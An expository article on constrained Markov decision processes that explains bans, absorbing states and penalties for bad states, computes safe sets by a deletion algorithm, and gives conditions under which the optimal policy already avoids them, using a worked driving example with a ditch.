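# Restricting a Markov decision process to avoid bad states, and when the best policy stays the same

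## What does it mean to restrict a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions made in a partly random world. It came out of operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and telecommunications engineers use it, and it is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn how to act.

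People who set up such a model often want to rule out certain outcomes, such as a robot falling over or a car ending up in a ditch. The plain model has only rewards and probabilities, with no way to forbid an outcome, so the behaviour with the highest average reward may include a small chance of disaster in exchange for a faster trip. Restricting the process means adding a rule that the bad outcomes must never happen. Sometimes the best behaviour already avoids them, so the rule doesn't reduce the reward. In other cases the rule changes the best behaviour and lowers the highest achievable reward. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions.

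### The original problem

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. In a small example, a driver at a junction wants to reach a goal and can take either a long, safe road or a quicker shortcut beside a ditch. On the shortcut, the car slides into the ditch with probability $q$.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Take the long road | First stretch | 0 |
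| Junction | Take the shortcut | Track with probability $1-q$, ditch with probability $q$ | 0 |
| First stretch | Drive on | Second stretch | 0 |
| Second stretch | Drive on | Goal | 10 |
| Track | Drive on | Goal | 10 |

The states are the car's possible locations. In each state the driver picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. This is the Markov property, which makes the state a sufficient summary of the past (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The goal is an absorbing state, where the car stays forever and collects no further reward.

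The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total reward finite even when the process runs forever, and it favours policies that reach the reward sooner. He also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. In the road example, $\gamma = 0.9$.

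A policy $\pi$ is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probabilities to take each one. Its value from a state is the discounted reward that it earns on average, and the original problem is to make this as large as possible:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

So $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$. Its companion $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best achievable value when the decision maker takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. The two fit together in the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

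$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Although $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, show why the equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at the value function multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeating this brings all guesses toward the same solution. Choosing an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state then gives the best policy, and no policy that randomizes or uses memory of the past can improve on it.

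We can calculate the value of the long road by working backwards from the goal. The second stretch is worth 10, because the next move gives a reward of 10. The first stretch is one move further away, so it is worth $0.9\times10=9$. Taking the long road from the junction is then worth $0.9\times9=8.1$.

For the shortcut one more number is needed, the value $w$ of being in the ditch. If the trip simply ends there, $w=0$. If a tractor pulls the car out and the driver still gets to the goal, $w$ is positive, and if there is only a repair bill, it is negative. The track, like the second stretch, is worth 10. The shortcut is then worth

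$$0.9\,\big[(1-q)\times 10+q\,w\big]=9(1-q)+0.9\,q\,w,$$

and $V^*$ at the junction is whichever is larger, this number or 8.1.

### Ban, absorption and penalty

The set $B$ consists of the bad states, which the designer wants the process never to enter. Here it contains only the ditch. A designer can forbid the actions that lead to $B$, make the bad states absorbing so that entry ends the process, or penalize entry. These are different problems and can have different solutions, though people often speak of them as interchangeable.

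A ban removes actions. The driver may no longer take the shortcut, however small $q$ is, as long as it is above zero. Taking it on one trip in a thousand breaks the ban too, so randomising offers no way round it. The constrained problem keeps the objective of the original problem and narrows the choice of policies:

$$V_C(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi\big(s_t\in B\ \text{for some}\ t\big)=0,$$

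where the process starts in $s$, outside $B$. At the junction $V_C=8.1$, whatever the values of $q$ and $w$.

In the road example, the designer can enforce the ban by removing a single action, but in general checking one move ahead is not enough. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of emergency braking. A car can still be clear of the obstacle but already be going too fast to stop, so a crash is certain even though every state so far has met the constraint. A ban therefore has to keep the process inside the safe set, the states from which some policy avoids $B$ with certainty.

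Absorption keeps every action available but changes what follows a bad one. The driver may still take the shortcut, but the trip ends if the car goes into the ditch. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, use the name "early-terminated MDP" for a process that stops as soon as it violates a constraint. If stopping adds no reward or penalty, absorption sets $w$ to zero, which can raise or lower the value of the shortcut. Suppose $q=0.2$ and a tractor makes the ditch worth 8. The shortcut is then worth 8.64 and the driver takes it. If the trip ends at the ditch, the shortcut is worth only 7.2 and the long road is better. Now suppose $q=0.05$ and the ditch brings repair bills worth $-20$. The shortcut is then worth only 7.65, so the driver avoids it. Ending the trip at the ditch removes the bills, which raises the shortcut's value to 8.55 and makes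 it the best choice, even though the rule was meant to keep the car out of the ditch.

This is why absorption usually comes with a price on entry. Sun and colleagues attach a termination reward, which they require to be low enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, use a fixed penalty $p$ on an absorbing set of failure states. Let $T$ be the first step at which the process is in a bad state, with $T=\infty$ if that never happens. The penalised problem is

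$$V_p(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{T}p\Big],$$

where the last term is zero on any run that stays out of $B$. Massiani and colleagues work with systems whose moves have no randomness; the expectation here extends their penalty to chancy moves like the shortcut. Plain absorption is the case $p=0$. On the road, a penalty amounts to $w=-p$, which makes the shortcut worth $9(1-q)-0.9\,q\,p$.

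The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP with a changed reward, so the usual methods apply to it, whereas Massiani and colleagues point out that constrained control problems are hard to solve in general. However, the penalty only discourages visits to bad states. With $q=0.05$ and $p=2$, for example, the shortcut is worth 8.46 and the long road 8.1, so the best policy keeps using the shortcut and occasionally incurs the penalty. In the constrained problem, the best policy takes the long road. A large enough $p$ would make the long road best in the penalised problem too.

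A policy that never enters $B$ earns the same in the original, constrained and penalised problems, because the designer's changes never affect it. So $V_C$ can never be higher than $V^*$ or $V_p$, and any disagreement between the problems must come from policies that have some chance of entering $B$.

### Loose and tight constraints

Banning states lowers the best achievable value only if the best policy of the original problem visits them. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it, and tight otherwise. They define this for processes with no randomness and a fixed number of steps, but the definition also works for processes without those limits. At the starting state, $V_C=V^*$ if the constraint is loose and $V_C<V^*$ if it is tight.

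The road example can show both a loose ban and a tight one. Suppose the trip ends at the ditch, so $w=0$. With $q=0.2$, the shortcut is worth $9\times0.8=7.2$ and the long road is worth 8.1. The driver would take the long road even without the ban, so the ban is loose. With $q=0.05$, the shortcut is worth $9\times0.95=8.55$, so the best unrestricted policy risks the ditch. The ban is then tight, because it lowers the best achievable value from 8.55 to 8.1.

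A driver who counts only average reward will avoid a very dangerous shortcut even without a ban. If the shortcut becomes only mildly dangerous, taking it is worth the risk to that driver, so the ban then lowers the average reward.

At $q=0.1$ both routes tie at a value of 8.1, so one optimal policy stays on the road and another risks the ditch. It makes sense to count the ban as loose here, because it does not lower the value. But a designer who solves the original problem and uses the first optimal policy found could still get the shortcut. Looseness guarantees that at least one optimal policy is safe, but others may not be.

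Sun and colleagues give simulated walking robots as an example of a loose constraint. The robot earns reward for moving forward, and many standard versions of the task end the episode when its centre of mass drops below some height. A robot on the ground makes little progress, so the fastest gait should be upright whether or not there is a rule against falling. This is plausible but not proven, and it depends on the details of the reward. For example, if the robot earned reward only for the distance covered in its first second, the best policy might be to dive forward.

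Their tight case is a maze with lava. The agent starts in the centre of a square 16 units wide and has 32 steps. Each step at the target, in the middle of the right-hand edge, gives a reward of 30, and every other step gives −0.1. Lava blocks the straight path to the target, so the agent has to go round it, and each extra step means one fewer step spent collecting the reward of 30. A policy found by solving the maze without the lava is useless once the lava counts.

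Whether a ban is loose or tight depends on the rewards, transition probabilities and starting point as well as the set of bad states. The ban on lava is tight, but it would become loose if the lava were in a corner that no sensible route passes through. Similarly, the ban on the ditch is loose at one value of $q$ and tight at another.

### A ban with certainty and a limit on expected cost

The phrase "constrained MDP" needs some care, because in most of the literature it refers to something weaker than a ban. In the version that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as one of the most popular, each step has a safety cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the policy has to keep the expected total cost below a threshold $\xi$:

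$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\xi,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount factor for costs. Belomestny and colleagues define constrained MDPs in the same spirit, with bounds on the averages of one or more additional reward streams.

A limit of this kind is a budget. Suppose landing in the ditch has a cost of 1, costs are undiscounted, and $\xi=0.1$. At $q=0.05$ the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.05, which is within the limit, so the driver may take it on every trip and land in the ditch about once in twenty trips. In one of the benchmarks that Sun and colleagues use, an agent collects apples among bombs, and a limit of 0.1 lets it hit a bomb once every ten games on average. This rule is reasonable for a game but wrong where a single entry into $B$ is a catastrophe, because a low average over many runs doesn't guarantee that the next run will avoid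 $B$.

The constrained problem with $V_C$ instead has a constraint that must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022), for instance, defines an almost surely constrained MDP, in which satisfying the constraint on average is not enough. If every entry into a bad state has a positive cost and the permitted cost is zero, the constraint bans entering bad states.

When costs are never negative, the budget is equivalent to the ban at $\xi=0$, because an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if all of them are zero, apart from events of probability zero. Massiani and colleagues use this fact to write their ban as a constraint on discounted risk, since a controller is safe exactly when that risk is zero. If costs can be negative, a limit of zero may still allow unsafe steps. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost is $1-\delta/(T+1)$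 in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ in a safe one, where $T$ is now the fixed length of the run. Without discounting, an expected total of at most zero then permits up to $\delta$ unsafe steps per run on average.

Besides being stricter than the budget, the ban makes value functions more useful. In a general constrained MDP, as Massiani and colleagues note, value functions are only of marginal use, because whether a risk is acceptable in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses elsewhere. With a ban there is no budget to share out, so their constrained problem is essentially an ordinary MDP on the safe set, and $V_C$ satisfies the usual Bellman equation with the maximum taken over fewer actions. Writing this equation requires knowing which actions are still allowed.

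## Which states and actions must be removed so that bad states are never reached?

Checking one move ahead fails for the car that is going too fast to stop, and it can also fail on the road if the danger is further along the shortcut. In this version, the shortcut leads with certainty to a bend, where the only action is to drive on. Driving on leads to the track with probability $1-q$ and to the ditch with probability $q$. Both actions at the junction pass a check of the next state, since neither the bend nor the first stretch of the long road is a bad state. But a driver who has reached the bend can no longer obey the ban, so the mistake was taking the shortcut at the junction, one move before the check could detect the danger.

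In the braking example from Yang and colleagues, a controller that plans only five steps at a time brakes too late to avoid a violation. A long enough planning horizon prevents this, and for a problem with finitely many states, a short algorithm computes how long it must be.

### The safe set

In symbols, the safe set is

$$K=\big\{s:\ \text{some policy } \pi \text{ has } \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t\in B\ \text{for some } t\mid s_0=s)=0\big\}.$$

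An action in a safe state is a safe action if all its possible next states are also in $K$:

$$A_K(s)=\big\{a:\ s'\in K\ \text{whenever}\ P(s'\mid s,a)>0\big\}.$$

Control theorists call this set the viability kernel. The name comes from viability theory, the study of which states leave a system at least one course that never fails. Massiani and colleagues use it for systems without randomness, where the controller fixes the whole course in advance. When transitions are random, the controller chooses only the action, so an action is safe only if every possible outcome is safe. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random systems through a stricter set, the invariance kernel.

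Papers on MDPs use other names for $K$. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) calls it the "almost-sure control invariant set", and *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (Li, Guo and Guo, 2023) calls it the "largest absorbing set". "Absorbing" here means that a suitable policy can keep the process inside the set forever, although the process may still move between states in the set.

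### Finding the safe set by deletion

Li and colleagues give an algorithm that finds $K$ in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows:

1. Delete every state in $B$.
2. Delete every action that has any chance of leading to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

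The remaining states are the safe set, and the remaining actions are the safe actions. The algorithm takes two rounds on the road with the bend, where the only action at the goal is to stay put.

| Round | Actions deleted | States deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Ditch |
| 1 | Drive on, at the bend | Bend |
| 2 | Take the shortcut, at the junction | None |

The deletions proceed backwards along the shortcut to the last place where the driver has a choice. The track is kept because a car that has passed the bend is out of danger, even though no safe policy starting at the junction reaches it. On the original road, where the car can slide as soon as it leaves the junction, the first round deletes the shortcut action, and the ditch is the only state removed.

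The algorithm deletes the bend for any $q$ above zero, so a modeller who rounds the probability of a rare accident down to zero can get a safe set that is too large. If every action in every state carries even a tiny risk of entering a bad state, the algorithm deletes everything and no policy can satisfy the ban.

The algorithm is easy to prove correct. Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so it must stop if there are finitely many states.

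The surviving states are safe because each has at least one action left, and that action can lead only to surviving states. A policy that always picks surviving actions stays within these states and so never enters $B$.

We still need to show that the algorithm deletes no safe state. The bad states count as deleted in round 0. Let $\rho$ be the smallest transition probability above zero. Every policy starting from a state deleted in round $n$ reaches $B$ within $n$ moves with probability at least $\rho^n$. For $n=0$, the state is already in $B$. For later rounds, every action in the state has a chance of at least $\rho$ of leading to a state deleted earlier, and from there, by induction, the chance of reaching $B$ in the remaining moves is at least $\rho^{n-1}$. Randomising between actions doesn't help, since the bound holds for each of them. So no policy is certain to avoid $B$ from a deleted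 state, and the remaining states form the largest safe set.

The number of rounds also determines how far ahead a planner has to look. After $n$ rounds, the remaining states are exactly those from which some policy is certain to avoid $B$ for the next $n$ moves. Suppose round $N$ is the last to delete a state. A planner that starts in $K$ and always chooses a plan certain to avoid $B$ for $N+1$ moves will never get trapped, because after each move it can still be certain of avoiding $B$ for another $N$ moves, which means it is still in $K$. On the road with the bend, $N=1$, so looking two moves ahead is enough.

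For $n$ states outside $B$ with at most $m$ actions each, Li and colleagues show that the work takes at most $mn(n+1)/2$ calculations. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is about two million, which a computer can do easily. The work is harder for real machines, because their positions and speeds vary continuously and their designers may not know exactly how they move. Massiani and colleagues note that designers rarely know the viability kernel accurately.

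### The lowest possible risk

Another way to find the safe set is to calculate risks. Let $h(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching $B$ that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It satisfies

$$h(s)=1\ \ \text{for } s\in B,\qquad h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\ \ \text{for } s\notin B.$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation with no rewards and no discounting. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it leads to, and the best action has the lowest risk. Li and colleagues prove that a single deterministic, memoryless policy achieves the minimum risk from every state. So if $h(s)=0$, some policy has no risk from $s$, and $K$ is exactly the set of states where $h$ is zero. On the road with the bend, $h$ is 1 in the ditch, $q$ at the bend and 0 everywhere else.

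Without discounting, the equation can have several solutions. Setting $h=1$ everywhere is always a solution, because an average of ones is one. In the road example, this would mean that even a car parked at the goal is certain to end up in the ditch. The true $h$ is the smallest non-negative solution.

We can find $h$ by starting with 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After $n$ sweeps, the value at $s$ is the lowest possible probability of reaching $B$ within $n$ moves, so the estimates rise towards $h$ from below. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that stopping early gives only a lower bound, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Suppose a car is stuck on ice, and at each step it slides into the ditch with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. The probability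 that it eventually slides into the ditch is 1, but the estimate after ten sweeps is only about 0.65.

Finding which states have zero risk can take far fewer sweeps than finding how large the other risks are. After $n$ sweeps, the estimate is above zero exactly in the states that the deletion algorithm has removed by round $n$. The icy patch gets a positive estimate in the first sweep, which is enough to show that it is unsafe.

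Once $K$ is known, the remaining risks are also easier to calculate. Li and colleagues set $h=0$ on the safe set $K$ and solve the equation only for the other states. The equation then has exactly one solution, because from any state outside $K$, every policy has at least some minimum risk of reaching $B$, so the process must eventually enter $B$ or $K$.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies* instead uses a linear programme to find the highest achievable probability of staying safe when starting from each state. The states where this probability is at least $\delta$ form a safe set for the required safety level $\delta$, and setting $\delta=1$ gives $K$. In that case, rounding can cause errors because a numerical solver may not reliably distinguish 1 from 0.9999999999. The deletion algorithm avoids this problem because it depends only on which transitions are possible.

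Massiani and colleagues bring discounting back in. They set every reward to zero and charge a penalty $p$ for failure, so that

$$V_p(s)=-p\,\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T],$$

where $T$ is again the time of entry into $B$. For any positive $p$, this is zero on the safe set and negative elsewhere, and because of the discounting the Bellman equation has only one solution. They use the method to recover the viability kernel of a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, on a grid of 401 by 301 states. But discounting also makes distant failures hard to see. With their discount factor of 0.6, a state that can delay failure for ten steps, but no longer, has a value of only about $-0.006p$.

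### What remains is an ordinary MDP

The constrained problem is an ordinary MDP whose states are the safe set $K$ and whose actions in state $s$ are $A_K(s)$. It keeps the original rewards and transition probabilities.

This follows if both problems allow the same policies. A policy that uses only safe actions stays in $K$, so it satisfies the ban. Conversely, suppose a policy starts in $K$ and has some chance of taking an unsafe action. It then has some chance of leaving $K$, and from any state outside $K$, every way of continuing has some chance of reaching $B$. Multiplying these chances gives a positive probability of reaching $B$, so the policy breaks the ban. A policy that satisfies the ban therefore takes only safe actions with probability 1, and it earns the same in both problems.

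The value of the constrained problem then satisfies

$$V_C(s)=\max_{a\in A_K(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in K}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_C(s')\Big],\qquad s\in K.$$

The standard results for discounted MDPs now apply, so choosing a maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. This policy is optimal from every state in $K$, however likely the process is to start in each one. Massiani and colleagues reach the same conclusions for systems without randomness, and the proof above also covers random moves. In the road example, each safe state has only one safe action left, so only one policy is possible.

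These properties depend on allowing no bad events at all. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study a rule that allows at most $\Delta$ units of damage in a run, again with certainty. In their example, going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right, so it has to keep count. A stationary policy can't keep count, and the only one that obeys the rule always goes right, which earns the least. No counting is needed when $\Delta=0$. For larger damage budgets, Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, which makes stationary policies sufficient again.

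The method also extends the deletion algorithm. For each action, it calculates the smallest budget that makes the action safe. This budget is the largest value, over all possible next states, of the damage done in getting to that state plus the smallest budget needed from there. Again, it matters only whether each probability is zero, and the safe actions are those that need a budget of zero.

### Separating feasibility from reward

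The reduction deals with safety first and reward second. It is also possible to put both into a single value function. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, do this with a barrier, a term that is zero for a safe move and minus infinity for an unsafe one. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, write the barrier as a logarithm. Let $D_{t+1}$ be 1 if the move at time $t$ causes damage, which here means entering $B$, and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is then

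$$\bar V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\log(1-D_{t+1})\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Since $\log 1=0$ and $\log 0=-\infty$, a safe policy keeps its ordinary value, while a policy with any chance of damage has a value of minus infinity, whatever its reward. Maximising $\bar V^\pi$ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

If unsafe moves carry an infinite penalty, one that has probability zero under the policy contributes zero times infinity, which is undefined. *Assured RL* avoids this by using a finite penalty for each unsafe move, taking the average, and only then letting the penalty grow without limit, so that impossible moves contribute nothing. Control engineers also use infinite penalties. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) puts one on leaving the permitted region, and finds that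 an optimal policy exists only on the largest part of that region in which some policy can stay whatever happens.

With bounded rewards and $\gamma<1$, the value splits into two parts for each policy:

$$\bar V^\pi(s)=V^\pi(s)+H^\pi(s),\qquad H^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\log(1-D_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the ordinary discounted reward, and $H^\pi$ is 0 if the policy is safe from $s$ and minus infinity if it is not. Both papers by Castellano and colleagues state the theorem with $\bar V^\pi$ on both sides. Their version is also true, because adding 0 changes nothing and minus infinity plus minus infinity is minus infinity, but the version with $V^\pi$ shows the separation more clearly.

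The barrier has its own optimal value for each state and action. Call it $\beta^*(s,a)$. It is 0 if some policy can avoid all damage after taking $a$ in $s$, and minus infinity otherwise. It satisfies

$$\beta^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D_{t+1})+\max_{a'}\beta^*(s_{t+1},a')\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

If any possible next state has a value of minus infinity, the average is minus infinity too. Applying the equation repeatedly, starting with zeros everywhere, gives an action the value minus infinity in the same round that the deletion algorithm would remove it. The starting point matters here as well, since minus infinity everywhere is another solution.

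The equation for $\beta^*$ doesn't include rewards, so the same barrier works for every task in the same environment, and an agent can learn it from observed damage alone. Within the safe set, the safe stationary policies are those that never choose an action marked with minus infinity.

The split holds for each policy separately, but solving the original problem and removing the unsafe actions afterwards may not give the best safe policy. On the original road, with $q=0.05$ and a trip that ends at the ditch, the junction is worth 8.55 without the ban and 8.1 with it. Suppose the driver starts at home and can either drive to the junction or take a bus worth 7.5. Both actions are safe. In the original problem, driving to the junction is worth $0.9\times8.55\approx7.70$, which is better than the bus. But the ban forces the driver onto the long road at the junction, so driving there is worth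 only $0.9\times8.1=7.29$, which is worse than the bus.

This matters for shields, which block disallowed actions before a machine carries them out. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train the agent with the shield already in place, so its estimates of future reward account for the blocked actions. Adding a shield to a finished policy would keep the driver out of the ditch, but the policy could still send the driver to the junction. Solving the problem again without the unsafe actions gives a policy that chooses the bus, with a value of 7.5.

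## When does the best policy of the original problem already avoid the bad states?

The driver at home needed a new policy because the old one relied on a shortcut that the ban forbids. If the best policy of the original problem is already safe, the designer can keep it and lose no reward. For a finite discounted MDP and any safe state $s$, a theorem gives the exact condition:

$$V_C(s)\le V^*(s),\quad\text{with equality exactly when some original optimal policy, started in } s, \text{ enters } B \text{ with probability } 0.$$

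The inequality holds because the constrained problem maximises the same reward over fewer policies. If one of the original optimal policies is safe from $s$, the constrained problem still allows it, and it has value $V^*(s)$, so the two values are equal. Conversely, suppose $V_C(s)=V^*(s)$. The constrained problem is an ordinary finite MDP on the safe set, so some safe policy has value $V_C(s)=V^*(s)$ and is therefore also optimal from $s$ in the original problem.

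The second half of the proof needs a best safe policy to exist. A ban on bad states guarantees this because it leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy, but other kinds of requirement do not. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability, at the lowest discounted cost. In the paper's example, the agent can wait for free or pay 1 to move to the target. If it moves with probability $\delta$ at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually, and its expected cost is $\delta/(1-\beta(1-\delta))$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. With $\beta=0.9$, the cost is about 0.09 for $\delta=0.01$ and about 0.01 for $\delta=0.001$. Policies that meet the requirement can therefore get as close as they like to zero, the lowest cost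 without the requirement, but none can achieve it, because an agent with zero cost waits forever and never arrives.

### A test based on optimal actions

The theorem is about whole policies, but looking at single actions is enough to apply it. Define the loss of an action as

$$\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\ge 0.$$

Optimal actions have a loss of zero. The shortfall of any policy $\pi$ is the discounted sum of the losses of its actions:

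$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Delta(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

By the Bellman equation, the reward at time $t$ equals $V^*(s_t)-\Delta(s_t,a_t)$ minus the discounted average of $V^*(s_{t+1})$. In the expected discounted sum of rewards, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only $V^*(s_0)$ minus the discounted losses. The value term left over at the last step shrinks to zero because of discounting as the number of steps grows.

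Since losses are never negative, a policy is optimal from $s$ exactly when, starting from $s$, it has no chance of taking an action with a positive loss. Savas and colleagues also use this rule. The policy's actions in states it never reaches from $s$ don't matter. To be optimal from every state, a policy must choose an optimal action in every state, and *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves this even when the discount factor varies from state to state.

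This gives a test for where the ban costs nothing:

1. Solve the original problem to find $V^*$ and $Q^*$.
2. Delete every action with $Q^*(s,a)<V^*(s)$.
3. Run the deletion algorithm for the safe set on what remains.

The deletion algorithm keeps a state exactly when $V_C=V^*$ at that state. This is because the policies that use only the remaining actions are the optimal ones, and the algorithm finds the states from which at least one of these policies is certain to avoid $B$.

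Take the road with the driver at home, $q=0.05$ and a trip that ends at the ditch. Step 2 deletes the bus and the long road, since neither is optimal. Step 3 then gives these results:

| State | $V^*$ | $V_C$ | Optimal action | Result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 7.70 | 7.5 | Drive to the junction | Deleted in round 2 |
| Junction | 8.55 | 8.1 | Take the shortcut | Deleted in round 1 |
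| First stretch | 9 | 9 | Drive on | Survives |
| Second stretch | 10 | 10 | Drive on | Survives |
| Track | 10 | 10 | Drive on | Survives |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | Stay put | Survives |

Checking only the home state would give the wrong answer, because driving from there to the junction is both safe and optimal, but the only optimal action at the junction is unsafe. If every safe state has an action that is both safe and optimal, no further checking is needed, because a policy that always picks such an action stays in $K$ and never incurs a loss. Therefore $V_C=V^*$ throughout $K$.

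Savas and colleagues use a similar test for whether their own problem has an optimal policy. They keep the actions that can still give the highest chance of reaching the target, then keep only the lowest-cost ones among them. An optimal policy exists exactly when some policy using only the remaining actions reaches the target from the start with that highest probability.

### One starting point or every starting point

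A ban can lower the value at the junction without lowering it at home. With $q=0.08$, the shortcut is worth $9\times0.92=8.28$, so the ban lowers the value at the junction from 8.28 to 8.1. Driving from home to the junction is worth $0.9\times8.28\approx7.45$, which is less than the bus at 7.5, so the best policy from home takes the bus with or without the ban. If every trip starts at home, the ban is therefore loose, even though the test deletes the junction.

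If the starting state is random, the ban leaves the average optimal value unchanged only if it leaves the optimal value unchanged at every state where the process might start. A gain at one state can't offset a loss at another, because $V_C$ is never higher than $V^*$.

### One optimal policy or every optimal policy

The theorem requires only that at least one optimal policy is safe. When the routes tie at $q=0.1$, for example, tossing a coin to choose between them is also optimal, but the driver lands in the ditch on one trip in twenty.

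We can check whether every optimal policy is safe from $s$ by following all the optimal actions from $s$ through every possible next state. If none of these paths enters $B$, every optimal policy is safe. If one does, a policy that follows it is optimal but unsafe. At the junction, every optimal policy is safe when $q$ is above 0.1, only some are safe when $q$ is exactly 0.1, and none are safe when $q$ is below 0.1.

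Massiani and colleagues include the stricter condition in their definition of a "safe value function", which requires all optimal controllers to be safe and to solve the constrained problem. This is useful if the designer can't control which optimal policy a program returns. A designer who can control it can break ties in favour of safety by choosing only actions that pass the test.

Exact ties are hard to detect on a computer because of rounding. One remedy is to let step 2 keep every action whose loss is at most some small $\varepsilon$. From each surviving state there is then a safe policy whose total shortfall is at most

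$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is 0.01. With the tolerance, the test no longer shows that the loss in value from the ban is exactly zero.

Breaking ties in favour of safety puts reward first and safety second. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) studies the opposite ranking. It considers the strategies that maximise the probability of never entering a bad state, and looks among them for the highest expected reward in runs that stay safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an example of a safety-first ranking in which the agent gives up a high reward on the right in one state because going left is safer. In another state both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

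From a state in $K$, ranking policies by safety first and then by the original reward gives the value $V_C$, while ranking them by reward first gives $V^*$. The two rankings therefore select the same policies exactly when the ban is loose.

### Making the bad states worse

Suppose a policy $\pi$ is optimal from $s$ in the original problem and never enters $B$ from there. If the designer forbids the bad states or lowers the rewards in them, $\pi$ stays optimal. These changes leave its own value as it was, and no rival gains from them. In symbols, let $V'$ be the value after the change. For any rival $\sigma$ that is still allowed,

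$$V'^{\pi}(s)=V^\pi(s)=V^*(s)\ge V^\sigma(s)\ge V'^{\sigma}(s).$$

Ending the process at the bad states can make them more attractive, as it did when it cancelled the repair bills worth $-20$. A penalty $p$ for entering them prevents this if $-p\le V^*(b)$ for every bad state $b$. Any policy that enters $B$ then gets no more from that point than it could have earned by acting optimally in the original problem, so its total value from $s$ is at most $V^*(s)$. With the repair bills, a penalty of 20 is enough.

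A related result covers optimal policies that occasionally enter dangerous states. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) train a "fear model", a neural network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few moves. They multiply this estimate by a factor $\lambda$ and subtract it from the agent's reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and rescale the total reward to the same range. If an optimal policy of the original problem visits dangerous states with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then the best policy under the penalty loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ of the original reward.

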